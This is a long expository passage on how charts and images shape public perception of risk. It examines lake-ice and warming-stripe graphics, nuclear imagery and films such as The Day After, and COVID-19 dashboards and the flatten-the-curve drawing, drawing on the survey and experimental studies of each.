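The model initially treats every year as equally likely to be the break, so the result depends on how well a break in each year fits the record. Suppose a lake froze in each of the first five winters, not in the sixth, again in the seventh, and not in the last three. With a break after the fifth winter, the best-fitting chance of freezing is 1 before it and 1/5 afterwards, so the probability of the whole record is 1⁵ × (1/5) × (4/5)⁴, or about 0.082. With a break after the second winter, the chances are 1 and 1/2, and the probability is 1² × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.004. The break after the fifth winter stands out because it makes the record about twenty times more probable, even though a steady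 decline could easily have produced the same record.

Temperatures vary a lot from one winter to the next, so the model treats much of a slow rise as ordinary scatter, and no year stands out as a likely break. When Liu and colleagues set the model to assume much less scatter than there was, it favoured particular years for temperatures as well. But the model only estimates where a single break is most likely to be and doesn't allow for a steady slope. It may explain why people agree more about where a break falls in lake data, but it doesn't show why they believe there is one.

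The effect may also arise partly because losing a skating season is sadder than a slightly warmer average. When the researchers relabelled the lake data as winters above or below 29°F, the effect shrank if the trend was unclear but changed little if it was clear. The main result also held for five real lakes, with ratings of 7.76 for ice charts and 6.71 for temperature charts, though the researchers had chosen the lakes with the strongest trends in freezing, which favoured the ice charts.

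### Do the two studies conflict?

Dawson and colleagues found that stripes did not change risk perception, while Liu and colleagues found that lake charts made climate change seem more serious. Both results can be true, because the studies compared different things. Dawson and colleagues showed British participants either stripes or no graph, then asked for their views on humanity's future, which most had formed long before. Liu and colleagues showed all their American participants a chart, then asked how much one town had changed, which participants had little other information about. They did not ask about willingness to act, which they left to future work.

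Rachit Dubey, one of Liu's co-authors, has suggested that their finding explains the appeal of the warming stripes. This is plausible because the switch from blue to red divides the years into two groups, much as ice and open water do. But the study did not include the stripes, which use sixteen shades to show continuous data. Hawkins could also move the line between blue and red by changing the baseline, whereas the freezing point of water is fixed. A direct test would be to show some people the stripes and others a line graph of the same temperatures, then ask both groups whether they see a break. Dawson and colleagues also recommend comparing stripes with line graphs.

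### The defence that stripes start conversations

Hawkins and his colleagues accept that the stripes don't suit every purpose, but value them for starting conversations, often among people who rarely discuss the climate. On this view, a test of temperature knowledge doesn't measure what the stripes are meant to do, and leaving out the labels may even help, because a stranger who sees an unexplained striped tie has a reason to ask about it.

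In 2019 the singer of the rock band Enter Shikari explained warming stripes on stage at each show of a tour, and up to 120 weather forecasters in 30 countries presented them on air during one annual campaign. The university's submission gives figures for downloads, readers and broadcasts, but has no estimate of how many conversations followed or whether they changed anyone's mind. An online survey that people take alone can't measure these effects either.

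One question in the first British study asked how willing people were to talk about climate change with someone who disagreed with them. Those who had seen no graph averaged 6.24 out of 10, and those who had seen the blue and red stripes averaged 5.48. The gap is about two standard errors, on one question out of seven, so it is weak evidence against the claim that stripes encourage people to talk. Libertatea's *România s-a încălzit puternic în ultimele decenii*, a Romanian newspaper article from June 2026, quotes Hawkins asking people not only to show their stripes and start conversations but also to act for the climate.

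## What did mushroom-cloud pictures and television films do to public fear of nuclear war?

A picture of a mushroom cloud shows a harm but not how likely it is. Warming stripes have no numbers on them, but each colour stands for a temperature that anyone can look up.

Nuclear war also differs from ozone loss and warming because it would arrive suddenly. Those problems build up over decades, so a graph can follow them. The risk of nuclear war can persist for decades with nothing to plot, and then whole cities could be destroyed within an hour. The Doomsday Clock is the best-known attempt to indicate the level of danger. Photographs and films can only show what the harm looks like, so the question is whether seeing it changes how much people fear nuclear war and what they do about it.

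### How a blurred column of smoke became a symbol

The picture of the Nagasaki bomb that *Life* magazine printed in August 1945 was an amateur's snapshot. The plane carrying the scientific cameras had to bank away from the blast, the cameras failed, and someone on board took the picture with a camera he had smuggled in. In *The Atomic Sublime*, Hales (1991) traced such pictures through the thirty leading American mass-market magazines between 1945 and 1960. He thinks a reader in 1945 could have mistaken the grainy, leaning cloud for a tornado or an oil refinery fire.

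The first photographs of the mushroom clouds showed no ground, city or people. *Life* printed pictures of the two clouds, then of Japanese cities wrecked by ordinary bombs, and then of Hiroshima, taken from so high up that the city looked hazy rather than destroyed. The magazine reported in its text that three-fifths of the city was gone. Writers had not yet settled on calling the cloud a mushroom, and also compared it to a waterspout, a pillar and a white puff.

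William Laurence of the *New York Times* was the only journalist on the Nagasaki raid. The head of the bomb project had hired him as its sole press source. Laurence described the cloud as a living thing that turned into a flower with creamy-white petals. Hales connects this language with the *sublime*, the mixture of terror and wonder that nineteenth-century Americans sought at Niagara Falls. In what he calls the atomic sublime, awe displaced horror. The explosion came to seem like a force of nature for which nobody in particular was responsible. Spectators admired it from a distance without thinking about the people underneath.

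Photographers got better pictures from bomb tests. At Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in 1946, they framed the cloud with palm trees and huts. In Nevada, where tests began in 1951, they could wait until the cloud looked most like a mushroom. A *Business Week* reporter who watched a Nevada test in 1952 realised afterwards that half a million people might have died if there had been a city below, but wrote that "that's not what you think at the time". The essay *Seeing the Bomb, Imagining the Future* adds that magazines surrounded these images with photographs of technicians and command centres, which suggested that competent people had the bomb under control.

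Readers sometimes saw the horror. In September 1952 *Life* published the first Japanese photographs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki taken on the ground, and called them terrible. But the magazines kept printing beautiful clouds beside their worrying articles, and Hales argues that the clouds reassured people. He bases this on what editors printed, and he also describes journals that attacked the bomb from the start. This evidence can show that awe dominated the large magazines, but not how many of their readers felt it.

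Businesses immediately began using the bomb to attract customers. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Culture* (2017) lists an "Atomic Cocktail" at the Washington Press Club within days of Hiroshima, and later a "bomb" ring in cereal boxes. Las Vegas casinos held parties where guests stayed up to watch the dawn tests. Beauty pageants crowned a "Miss Atomic Bomb" in a dress shaped like a mushroom cloud, and the surrounding county put the cloud on its official seal. The design writer Steven Heller noted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2007) that by 1947 the Manhattan telephone directory listed 45 businesses that did not make bombs but had "atomic" in their names.

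People who recognised the mushroom cloud disagreed about its meaning, with some seeing victory in it and others a massacre. Soon after the war, the artist Robert Osborn drew it with a smirking skull for a face. In 1995 the US Postal Service planned a stamp of the Hiroshima cloud, with a caption crediting atomic bombs with hastening the end of the war, but cancelled it after the Japanese government protested.

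### What nuclear fear tracks

Pictures that show no victims may have affected how people imagine nuclear war. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than fifty studies, most of them surveys of American adults. People asked to describe a nuclear war mentioned about twice as many abstract things ("destruction", "chaos") as concrete ones, and they described ruined buildings more than injured people. Hiroshima survivors talk almost entirely about human misery. The contrast fits Hales's account, though people tend to describe any event they haven't lived through in general terms.

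In the 1950s about 40% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, and by the early 1980s about 70% did. In one Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of such a war in their lifetimes at one in three on average. Fiske points out that these answers together imply roughly a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack, and that a patient whose doctor gave those odds would be very upset. Yet most people seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing about it. In the terms used for climate change, risk perception was high but salience was low.

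Nuclear war's prominence as a public issue rose and fell with events rather than with the size of the arsenals. In 1959, 64% of Americans named it as the country's most pressing issue. By 1964 only 16% did, although the US stockpile had more than doubled. The museum attributes the drop to the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis, the hotline between Washington and Moscow, the 1963 test ban and the distraction of Vietnam. Some of these may have made war less likely, so the drop wasn't necessarily a mistake, and there is no measurement of the true probability to check it against. Respondents were also naming the most pressing issue, so fewer could choose nuclear war even if they feared it as much as before.

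*The psychological power of nuclear weapons* (Wellerstein, 2016) summarises the historian Spencer Weart's study of nuclear images, which argues that they are powerful because they combine a real, unprecedented force with very old stories about deadly rays, invisible contamination and the end of the world. Politicians and campaigners use the images for their own purposes, but can't control the effects of the fear they create. A government that stresses the horror of Soviet bombs may win support for building its own, but also convince people that civil defence is pointless. Warnings about fallout can turn people against nuclear power stations.

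Wellerstein, also a historian, thinks Americans feared the bomb too little in the late 1940s and somewhat too much in the 1950s, but he doubts that statistics can settle how much fear is right. Judged only by past frequency, a nuclear exchange is nothing to worry about because none has ever happened, but worry may be one reason for that. Wellerstein asks where the world would be if Kennedy and Khrushchev had not been afraid in 1962.

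### The nuclear harm that people could measure

Nuclear testing itself caused diffuse harm. On 1 March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, spread radioactive dust over several inhabited atolls and a Japanese fishing boat 80 miles away, exposing all 23 crew members. The test made "fallout" a household word. Smaller amounts of fallout drifted around the world, and nobody could see them or tell which illnesses they caused.

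Much of the concern was about strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions that behaves chemically like calcium. It falls on grass, cows eat the grass, and children who drink the milk build some of it into their bones and teeth. From the late 1950s the US Public Health Service measured strontium-90 in milk from several cities. In December 1958 scientists and residents in St. Louis, Missouri, began the Baby Tooth Survey, which asked parents to send in their children's shed teeth. Its director, the physician Louise Reiss, published the first results in *Science* in November 1961. They showed strontium-90 rising in the teeth of children born in the early 1950s, as testing expanded.

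Baby teeth were a personal indicator of fallout, but they gave a reading far later than milk did. A front tooth takes up strontium-90 mainly before birth and in the first months of life, and the child sheds the tooth at about six or seven. Later analyses are often quoted as showing about fifty times as much strontium-90 in children born in 1963 as in those born in 1950. Nobody could have known that figure in 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, because children born that year had not yet shed their baby teeth.

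The tooth survey also began too late to have prompted the negotiations. The three governments opened formal talks on a test ban in October 1958, two months before the survey began, and had stopped testing by the end of that year. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, shortly before Reiss's paper appeared. The measurements could still have made it harder for governments to let the talks fail. When President Kennedy explained the treaty to Americans in July 1963, the second of his four reasons for it was to free the world from the dangers of fallout.

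Historians generally treat the fallout measurements as one influence among several on the 1963 test ban treaty. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, gives popular pressure much of the credit, and much of the protest was about fallout. Accounts centred on diplomacy give more weight to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and the long dispute over inspections. The treaty still allowed underground tests, which fits both explanations equally well. Testing underground keeps most of the radioactivity out of milk, and underground tests were the ones that governments couldn't agree how to inspect.

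Hales, who otherwise writes about pictures, calls the outcome an "unexpected triumph of abstraction over visual concreteness". Nobody could photograph strontium-90, yet opposition to testing grew while the government was still releasing spectacular photographs of mushroom clouds. The arms race continued after testing moved underground, but the harm people had been measuring began to decline.

### *The Day After* and the movement that came before it

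On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Pictures of mushroom clouds had inspired awe, often called the atomic sublime, but the film showed what the attack did to people on the ground. A farmer's family hides in a basement, a hospital in Lawrence fills with people dying of radiation sickness, and a doctor goes home to die in the ruins of his house.

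*Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, which made it the most-watched television film up to that time. Its rating was 46, meaning 46% of homes with a television tuned in, and its share was 62, meaning 62% of homes watching television at the time had it on. The country had about 84 million homes with a television, so some 38.5 million were tuned in, and an audience of 100 million would average 2.6 people per home. Other researchers give a more cautious figure of over 80 million.

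Public alarm about nuclear war predated the film, though the film is sometimes remembered as its start. The nuclear freeze movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their arsenals. By 1982, as many as eight in ten Americans favoured a freeze in polls, and in June of that year hundreds of thousands marched in New York. Television advertisements with Hollywood actors urged Californians to vote for a freeze, as The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* showed. Powell's master's thesis finds that Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent peaked in 1982 and was falling when the film came out.

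An ABC executive, Brandon Stoddard, had the idea for the film after seeing *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about an accident at a nuclear power station. The idea did not come from the freeze campaign, but the screenwriter drew on anti-nuclear books and material from Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group in the freeze movement. Campaigners obtained advance copies, organised viewing parties and put their members on more than 150 television programmes around the broadcast. One told the *New York Times* that ABC was "doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Any change after the broadcast on 20 November could therefore have come from the film, the campaign or the weeks of argument about both.

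### What the before-and-after surveys found

Social scientists had weeks of notice, and dozens of teams prepared studies. Three of them show the range of designs and results.

| Study | Design | What moved | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and Sigelman, as Fiske reports them | Survey before and after the film | Time spent thinking about nuclear war; worry, mostly among less-educated viewers; pessimism about shelter, food and medical care | Views on nuclear policy |
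| Schofield and Pavelchak | Household survey two weeks before the film, and the same people again afterwards | Salience; intention to take part in anti-nuclear activity (up); sense of being able to make a difference and desire to survive a war (down) | Views on nuclear policy, in Fiske's summary of the team's early reports |
| Crossen and colleagues | Random national telephone surveys on the night, before and after the broadcast | Support for President Reagan (up) | Views on armaments and nuclear war |

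Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found many of the changes across their whole sample, not just among people who had watched the film. The controversy evidently had an effect too. The usual comparison of viewers with non-viewers would therefore understate the effect of the whole event, because someone who missed the film could still have been influenced by reading about it for two weeks.

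The timing of the first interview matters for the same reason. For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), including William Adams of George Washington University, interviewed people on the evening of the broadcast. The publicity had already had its effect by then, so they could measure only what the film itself added. It added very little, apart from a "rally-round-the-flag" effect in Reagan's favour. One possible reason is that Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC straight after the film and said that avoiding such a war had been the aim of American policy all along. The Adams team found much the same for *Amerika*, ABC's 1987 series about a Soviet occupation under the United Nations flag. The share of viewers who thought the UN was doing a good job went from 49% to 50%, according to EPPC (1987), a Washington think tank.

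More than a dozen studies of *The Day After*, using national, local and classroom samples, consistently found that it did not change what people wanted the government to do about nuclear weapons. The film made nuclear war more prominent in viewers' minds, but this effect faded within several weeks. Similarly, a 1970 study of an earlier film, the documentary *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, found that it made viewers more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war but did not change their policy views.

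Fiske attributes this to salience, since thinking more about a subject strengthens people's existing views rather than reversing them. The television news programme *The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour* filmed two politically active families who illustrate her point. The parents in one family opposed a freeze and called the film propaganda, while those in the other supported it and called the film a slap in the face to the complacent. Support for a freeze also had little room to grow, because 77% of Americans already backed one if both sides observed it.

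Researchers disagree about whether the film made people feel powerless. According to Fiske's review, people's sense of political influence and their estimates of how likely war was hardly changed. Schofield and Pavelchak report that people's sense of influence fell and that their estimates of the likelihood of war changed. The two accounts are not independent, since Fiske drew on early reports of the same survey, and Schofield and Pavelchak's 1989 article is the fuller one. Its respondents felt less able to influence events after the film, but said they were more likely to take part in anti-nuclear activities. Stating an intention in a survey takes little effort, though, and most people who contacted anti-nuclear groups wanted information.

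It is also unclear how many people acted on the night of the broadcast. Overpeck reports that the White House needed a day to count its calls, while Fiske found no flood of calls or letters to the government or the networks. Overpeck also reports that the predicted panic did not occur and that the hotlines set up to calm viewers were mostly quiet.

### One viewer in particular

Ronald Reagan saw the film before the public did. In his memoirs he wrote that it "left me greatly depressed" and made him resolve to do everything possible to maintain a deterrent and prevent nuclear war. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Reagan took a more conciliatory tone toward the Soviet Union in January 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles.

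Overpeck sees no immediate effect on policy. Two days after the broadcast, Reagan said the film told people nothing they didn't already know. He went ahead with placing new missiles in Europe, and the United States and the Soviet Union didn't return to arms talks for more than a year. He did speed up research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned missile shield, but he had announced it in March 1983, months before he saw the film. The same autumn, Soviet pilots shot down a Korean airliner and the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for an attack. The film clearly upset Reagan, but it is much harder to say whether it changed his mind, since it strengthened views he already held. The surveys found the same effect in ordinary viewers.

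### *Threads*

The BBC first showed *Threads*, the British counterpart to *The Day After*, on 23 September 1984 to about seven million people. It follows two families in Sheffield through a nuclear attack, then the survivors through thirteen years of cold, hunger and social collapse. Many who saw it describe it as the most frightening thing they ever watched on television, but these are memories, and no British before-and-after study has become as well known as the American ones. Britain already had a mass movement against nuclear weapons, with very large demonstrations in London in 1983, so *Threads*, like *The Day After*, reached a public that was already arguing about the bomb.

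### Does the stock picture now get in the way?

Some campaigners think that the mushroom cloud now harms their cause. Arnold and Krenčeyová (2024), in *Un-Stereotyping Nuclear Weapons*, a guide for journalists written for Lex International, argue that editors use clouds and missile launches as default illustrations, which make nuclear weapons look remote, powerful and permanent. A cloud also suggests that the story ends with the explosion, which is where it begins for survivors. The guide recommends pictures of the people whom the weapons harm, the companies that profit from them, and the diplomats and activists working on disarmament.

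*Seeing the Bomb, Imagining the Future* describes a different problem, that the cloud largely disappeared from mainstream news after 2001, even as officials talked about nuclear terrorism, and survived as a joke on mugs and paperweights. The two accounts cover different years, but neither counts pictures, so it isn't clear how often people now see the cloud in the news. Arnold and Krenčeyová also argue that the cloud makes people feel powerless, but they do not test this on viewers.

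Research from the 1980s gives their advice mixed support. *The Day After* showed victims to tens of millions of people and made the subject more salient, but the Schofield and Pavelchak survey suggests it also left people feeling less able to do anything. Pictures of suffering could therefore deepen the powerlessness that the guide is meant to reduce. Its other recommendation, to show people working on solutions, has better support. In Fiske's review, anti-nuclear activists differed from everyone else mainly in two ways. They thought about nuclear war often and in concrete detail, and they believed that citizens acting together could prevent it. The film could supply the concrete detail, but it contained nothing about political action. The surveys don't show whether the belief or the activism came first, though, and people may come to believe in political action because they have taken part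 in it.

Wellerstein's website, NUKEMAP, is another attempt to make the danger concrete. It opens on a map of the nearest large city. The user picks a weapon, from a small battlefield warhead to the largest the Soviet Union designed, and the site draws circles for the reach of the blast, heat and radiation and estimates how many people would be killed or injured. This makes the harm feel closer than a photograph of a Pacific test can, and lets people see how much the size of the weapon matters. But as Wellerstein acknowledges, the site shows only what a bomb would do if it went off, not how likely that is.

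## What did people learn from COVID-19 dashboards and the flatten-the-curve drawing?

In 2020, anyone with a phone could check COVID-19 dashboards, websites that showed case counts, deaths and maps on one screen and updated them daily or even hourly. Around the same time, a drawing of two humps with the slogan "flatten the curve" and no data spread around the world. Researchers tested both on the public during the pandemic, so most of the evidence on what viewers learned comes from 2020.

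### How the Johns Hopkins map got its numbers

Ensheng Dong, a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, designed the best-known COVID-19 dashboard after he heard about a new illness spreading in China. He and Lauren Gardner, an engineering professor there, released it on 22 January 2020. Dong wanted "to alarm people that the situation was getting worse" (World Economic Forum, *The world's leading COVID-19 tracker is closing down*, 2023). The map had 140 million views by mid-February (*Geographical tracking and mapping of coronavirus disease COVID-19/severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus*, 2020). A photograph published by NPR (2023) shows it on display at a Capitol Hill briefing in early March, when the United States had only 245 confirmed cases.

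Gardner's team collected counts that others had published, at first from a single Chinese website, and typed them in by hand. Gardner (2020) notes in a set of slides that this manual process "did not scale", and from 1 February software did part of the work. *COVID-19 Knowledge Resource Categorization and Tracking* lists Twitter feeds, online news and messages to the team among the sources, and adds that staff checked the numbers with health departments. By July 2020 the team was collecting reports from more than 3,500 locations and updating the map every hour, according to *Recognizing the importance of COVID-19 data wrangling*. People still had to check what the software copied, and in March 2022 some agencies were still publishing figures in formats that computers couldn't read.

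The survey study *Web-Based COVID-19 Dashboards and Trackers in the United States* calls the Johns Hopkins centre an "aggregator of aggregators" because it took its American data from projects that had gathered the numbers elsewhere. This limits how far one dashboard can confirm another. Two dashboards that agree on the number of cases in Ohio may both have copied the figure from the same health department, whereas Scripps and NOAA use separate instruments to measure carbon dioxide in the air.

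A change in the counting rules can also look like a change in the epidemic. In February 2020, Hubei, the Chinese province where the outbreak began, started to include patients whom doctors had diagnosed without a positive laboratory test, and added nearly 15,000 cases in one day. Gardner's slides mark the point when the reporting criteria changed.

The Johns Hopkins University team stopped collecting data on 10 March 2023 because, according to its closing notice, US states were publishing less and less pandemic data and the federal government had expanded its own capacity to collect it. An aggregator can't continue once its sources stop reporting.

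### Why a case count mixes infections with testing

Even a perfectly collected case count isn't a count of infections. Gardner, in *Tracking COVID-19 in Real-time*, describes the map as tracking "reported confirmed cases". A laboratory can confirm an infection only if somebody tests the person who has it, so:

confirmed cases = people tested × share of them who test positive

Suppose 2,000 people in a town are infected in one week. Its clinics test 1,000 people, most of whom feel ill, and one in ten tests positive, so the town reports 100 cases. The table shows two possibilities for the following week, assuming the tests are always accurate and the clinics keep testing the same kinds of people.

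| | Week 1 | Week 2, if tests double | Week 2, if infections double |
|---|---|---|---|
| People infected | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| People tested | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Share testing positive | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Confirmed cases | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Share of infections found | 5% | 10% | 5% |

A town's reported cases can double because infections doubled or because its clinics ran twice as many tests. If only the tests doubled, the town has no more infected people than before, and its clinics have found more of them. The share of tests that come back positive shows which happened, because it rises only when infections do.

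In practice, clinics that expand testing usually start to reach people with mild symptoms or none, so the share of tests that come back positive drops. If only 4% of the second thousand tests came back positive, the town would report 140 cases with the same number of infections. Case counts can also hide a rise in infections. If infections doubled while a shortage of kits cut testing to 500 people, the town would again report 100 cases, and the graph would look flat. Counting deaths avoids part of this problem but adds a delay of some weeks.

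### What map viewers learned

In May 2020, Thorpe, Scherer and colleagues tested six COVID-19 maps that people were using, including two from Johns Hopkins and one from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They randomly assigned 2,676 American adults to see one of the maps or none (*Exposure to Common Geographic COVID-19 Prevalence Maps and Public Knowledge, Risk Perceptions*, 2021). Those who saw a map could keep looking at it while they answered the questions.

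| | No map | Any map | Larger than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of total cases (0–1) | 0.60 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Knowledge of cases per head (0–1) | 0.44 | 0.47 | No |
| Own risk from COVID-19 (1–7) | 3.83 | 3.79 | No |
| Pandemic in two weeks' time (1 = much worse, 7 = much better) | 3.77 | 4.02 | Yes, narrowly |
| Intention to follow official guidelines (0–100) | 87.83 | 86.09 | No |

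People who saw a map learned the quantity it showed but did badly on the one it left out. On total cases, viewers of maps of cases per head scored 0.46, while viewers of maps of totals scored 0.60, the same as people who saw no map. On cases per head, viewers of the per-head maps scored 0.56 and viewers of the maps of totals scored 0.42. Overall, people who saw a map knew slightly less about total cases than people who saw none, because viewers of the per-head maps scored lower.

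The researchers used the question about the next two weeks to measure risk to society. Map viewers were a little more optimistic, the opposite of what Dong had hoped for. But the difference of 0.25 points is only about 0.15 standard deviations, and its 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.48. It also rests on a single question that the maps couldn't help anyone answer, because a map of cases so far doesn't show whether they are rising or falling. By late May respondents had been hearing case counts for months, and their intention to follow the guidelines was already close to the top of the scale, so one more picture could add little, as with the warming stripes.

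*Design for Pandemic Information* compared graphs of daily cases and found that a stacked area graph, which fills in the space under the line, caused the most anxiety and the strongest intentions to keep a distance, followed by a bar graph and then a line graph. People who saw the stacked area graph also tended to overestimate the number of daily cases, while those who saw the line graph tended to underestimate it.

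### Two axes for the same deaths

A graph over time shows a trend, which a map of totals can't, but its axis can mislead. Equal distances on a linear axis represent equal numbers of deaths, while on a logarithmic axis they represent equal multiplications, so the climb from 1,000 to 2,000 is as tall as the climb from 10,000 to 20,000. Newspapers such as the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times* used logarithmic axes because they show exponential growth as a straight line and any slowing as a bend. If total deaths rise from 10,000 to 20,000 in one week and to 35,000 in the next, the second week has 5,000 more deaths than the first, but its climb on a logarithmic axis is about a fifth shorter.

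Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 US residents a graph of American COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020. Half saw a linear axis and half a logarithmic one. Asked whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April, 83.79% of the linear group answered correctly, against 40.66% of the logarithmic group. Guessing would give the right answer about half the time, so the logarithmic graph seems to have misled many viewers. The gap was wider for a graph of an invented infection, which nobody could have known about beforehand. The regression results imply that 92% of the linear group and 10% of the logarithmic group answered that question correctly.

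The participants also predicted the death toll one week ahead. The linear group's average prediction was 63,429 and the logarithmic group's was 71,250, while the actual toll was 54,256. The linear group did better, but more than half of its members still gave predictions outside the 99% range of a standard forecasting model. Both groups were about equally confident.

Romano, Sotis and colleagues presented the experiment in a blog post, and a reader objected that the questions suited the linear graph. All were about changes over roughly a week, which are easy to judge from the height of a line. People might do better with a logarithmic graph if asked whether transmission had slowed or what would happen in four weeks. The researchers agreed they couldn't rule this out. To make the test realistic, they had copied their graph from Worldometers, a widely used website. The logarithmic version had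 no marks between 10,000 and 100,000.

Romano and colleagues also concluded that the axis changed people's worry and their views on policy, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about comprehension. In a simple comparison, the linear group was slightly more worried about the health crisis (p = 0.08), and the two groups barely differed on closing businesses, wearing masks or paying a tax to supply them. Clear differences emerged only when the researchers held other answers constant, including whether people had understood the graph and, for the policy questions, how worried they were. People gave those answers after seeing the graph, so holding them constant could distort the result, as in the warming-stripes regression. A study a week later found that the axis affected policy views, while one with Canadian respondents found no effect.

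### Falling counts and rising danger

Daily case counts can also lead people to make the bathtub error that Sterman and Booth Sweeney found among students at MIT. The water in the tub is the number of active cases, or people who are currently ill. If 300 people in a city fall ill in one week and 150 recover, active cases rise by 150. If 250 fall ill the next week and 220 recover, the headline shows a fall in new cases, but active cases have risen by another 30.

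In *Interpreting time-series COVID data*, Harman, Weinhardt and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 551 students at universities in Louisiana and Alberta to one of four displays of simulated figures. The students saw nine weeks of data, one week at a time, and imagined that the data came from their own city. New cases peaked in week 3 and active cases in week 4. After each week, the students rated how concerned they would be about catching the virus, from 1 to 5.

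| Display | Concern in week 3 | Concern in week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Graph of new and resolved cases | 3.88 | 3.14 |
| The same graph, with the number of active cases above it | 3.99 | 3.40 |
| The same graph, with a separate graph of active cases beside it | 4.07 | 3.63 |
| New, resolved and active cases on one graph, with the numbers | 4.03 | 4.00 |

In the first group, which saw the kind of graph news media usually printed, more than 60% of students became less concerned just as active cases peaked. Their stated willingness to wear masks, keep their distance and stay at home also fell. Printing the number of active cases helped a little. Only the combined graph, on which the line for active cases ran far above the line for new cases, kept concern steady.

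The students who saw the combined graph may not have understood accumulation any better. Harman and colleagues assumed that viewers would keep matching their concern to the most prominent line, so they made active cases the most prominent. This method is useful, but it depends on the designer knowing which line matters.

Active cases may also not be the right measure of danger. People with COVID-19 are most infectious around the time their symptoms begin, and many who still count as active are isolating at home or no longer infectious. The chance of meeting an infectious person may therefore peak somewhat earlier than the number of active cases. If so, part of the students' relief was reasonable.

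### Beliefs about counts and beliefs about risk

A dashboard could have taught people the numbers without changing how endangered they felt. Heffetz and Ishai (2021), in *Which Beliefs?*, tested this with a daily online survey of 13,880 American adults between March and August 2020. They asked respondents how many people in their state had caught the virus, how many would have caught it a month later, and what the average chance was that a person in the state would catch it in the next month.

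The answers to the second and third questions should match. In a state of 10 million people, someone who expects 20,000 new infections in the next month expects 0.2% of residents to catch the virus, so the average resident's chance is also 0.2%.

People's beliefs about case numbers tracked the official figures reasonably well over time and between states, though they were about half as high on average. Their beliefs about the chance of infection were on average 79 times higher than their own case predictions implied. In the example, that would be about 16%. The two sets of answers were only weakly correlated, at 0.13.

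When Heffetz and Ishai asked about confirmed cases and actual cases separately, the average answer for actual cases was 17% lower than for confirmed cases. This suggests that respondents' high estimates of risk did not come from a belief that testing missed most infections, which would have justified them. Many people apparently took the official count to be the number of infections, the mistake illustrated by the testing example.

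Respondents who perceived a higher chance of infection tended to report taking more of nine precautions (a correlation of 0.20), but the number they reported had almost no correlation with their beliefs about cases. The tenth of respondents with the lowest risk estimates, around 0.2%, had the most realistic view of the danger but reported the fewest precautions, 4.0 on average. The tenth with the highest estimates, around 66%, reported 5.8.

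A correlation of 0.20 is weak, and worried people may give high answers to any question about risk. The wording also matters. When Heffetz and Ishai reworded the question about cases in early 2021 to resemble the one about chances, the answers became just as unrealistic, and just as closely linked to behaviour, as the answers about chances. They suggest that officials who want to influence behaviour might do better to announce chances of infection than case counts, but they acknowledge that people who learned the true chance might relax. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed and, like most surveys from this period, relies on what people said they did.

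### From a planning guide to a slogan

Dashboards showed how many people had caught the virus, and the flatten-the-curve drawing showed what to do about it. The drawing comes from a 2007 CDC guide to planning for an influenza pandemic for which there was no vaccine. Boumans (2021) traces its history in *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19*. The CDC's chart already had the tall hump and the low one, and it numbered three goals for precautions: delaying the epidemic until a vaccine was ready, lowering the peak, and reducing the total number of people who fell ill.

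Rosamund Pearce, a data journalist at *The Economist*, redrew the chart for an article in February 2020. She kept the shapes as close to the original as she could because she worried that readers would mistake a sketch for a forecast. "Once you've drawn these shapes, they look authoritative," she said. Her version left out the three numbers. Hamilton (2021), in *'Flatten the curve' was everywhere, but it didn't change people's pandemic attitudes*, points out that this omission removed the message that precautions could also reduce the total number of infections.

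Drew Harris, who teaches population health, then adapted the *Economist* chart for Twitter and added a dotted line for the capacity of the health care system. The tall hump rose above the line and the low one stayed under it. The chart had no scale, so the line didn't represent any particular hospital or number of beds. But it showed viewers why a lower peak mattered, since patients above the line would have nowhere to go. Nan Li, who studies science communication at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thinks the message connected with people because they could imagine their local hospital filling up.

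The microbiologist Siouxsie Wiles saw Harris's post in late February and thought it didn't show how individuals could affect the curve. She and the cartoonist Toby Morris turned it into an animation for the New Zealand magazine *The Spinoff*. It alternates between a person who shrugs off the virus, under a steep curve, and one who takes precautions, under a low one. *Going viral* (Wiles, Morris and Priestley, 2023) reports that they released it on 9 March 2020, two days before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and that it had over 10 million impressions on Twitter in three days. Impressions count how often a post appears on a screen, so fewer people than that saw it.

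### The arithmetic behind the humps

The humps come from a model that divides a population into people who can still catch the disease (S), people who are infected (I), and people who have recovered or died (R). Written as shares of the population, they change as follows:

dS/dt = −βSI  dI/dt = βSI − γI  dR/dt = γI

Here β measures how quickly infected people pass the disease on, and γ measures how quickly they stop being infectious. The ratio β/γ is the *basic reproduction number*, R₀, the average number of people one case infects when everyone is still susceptible. If people meet less often, both β and R₀ fall.

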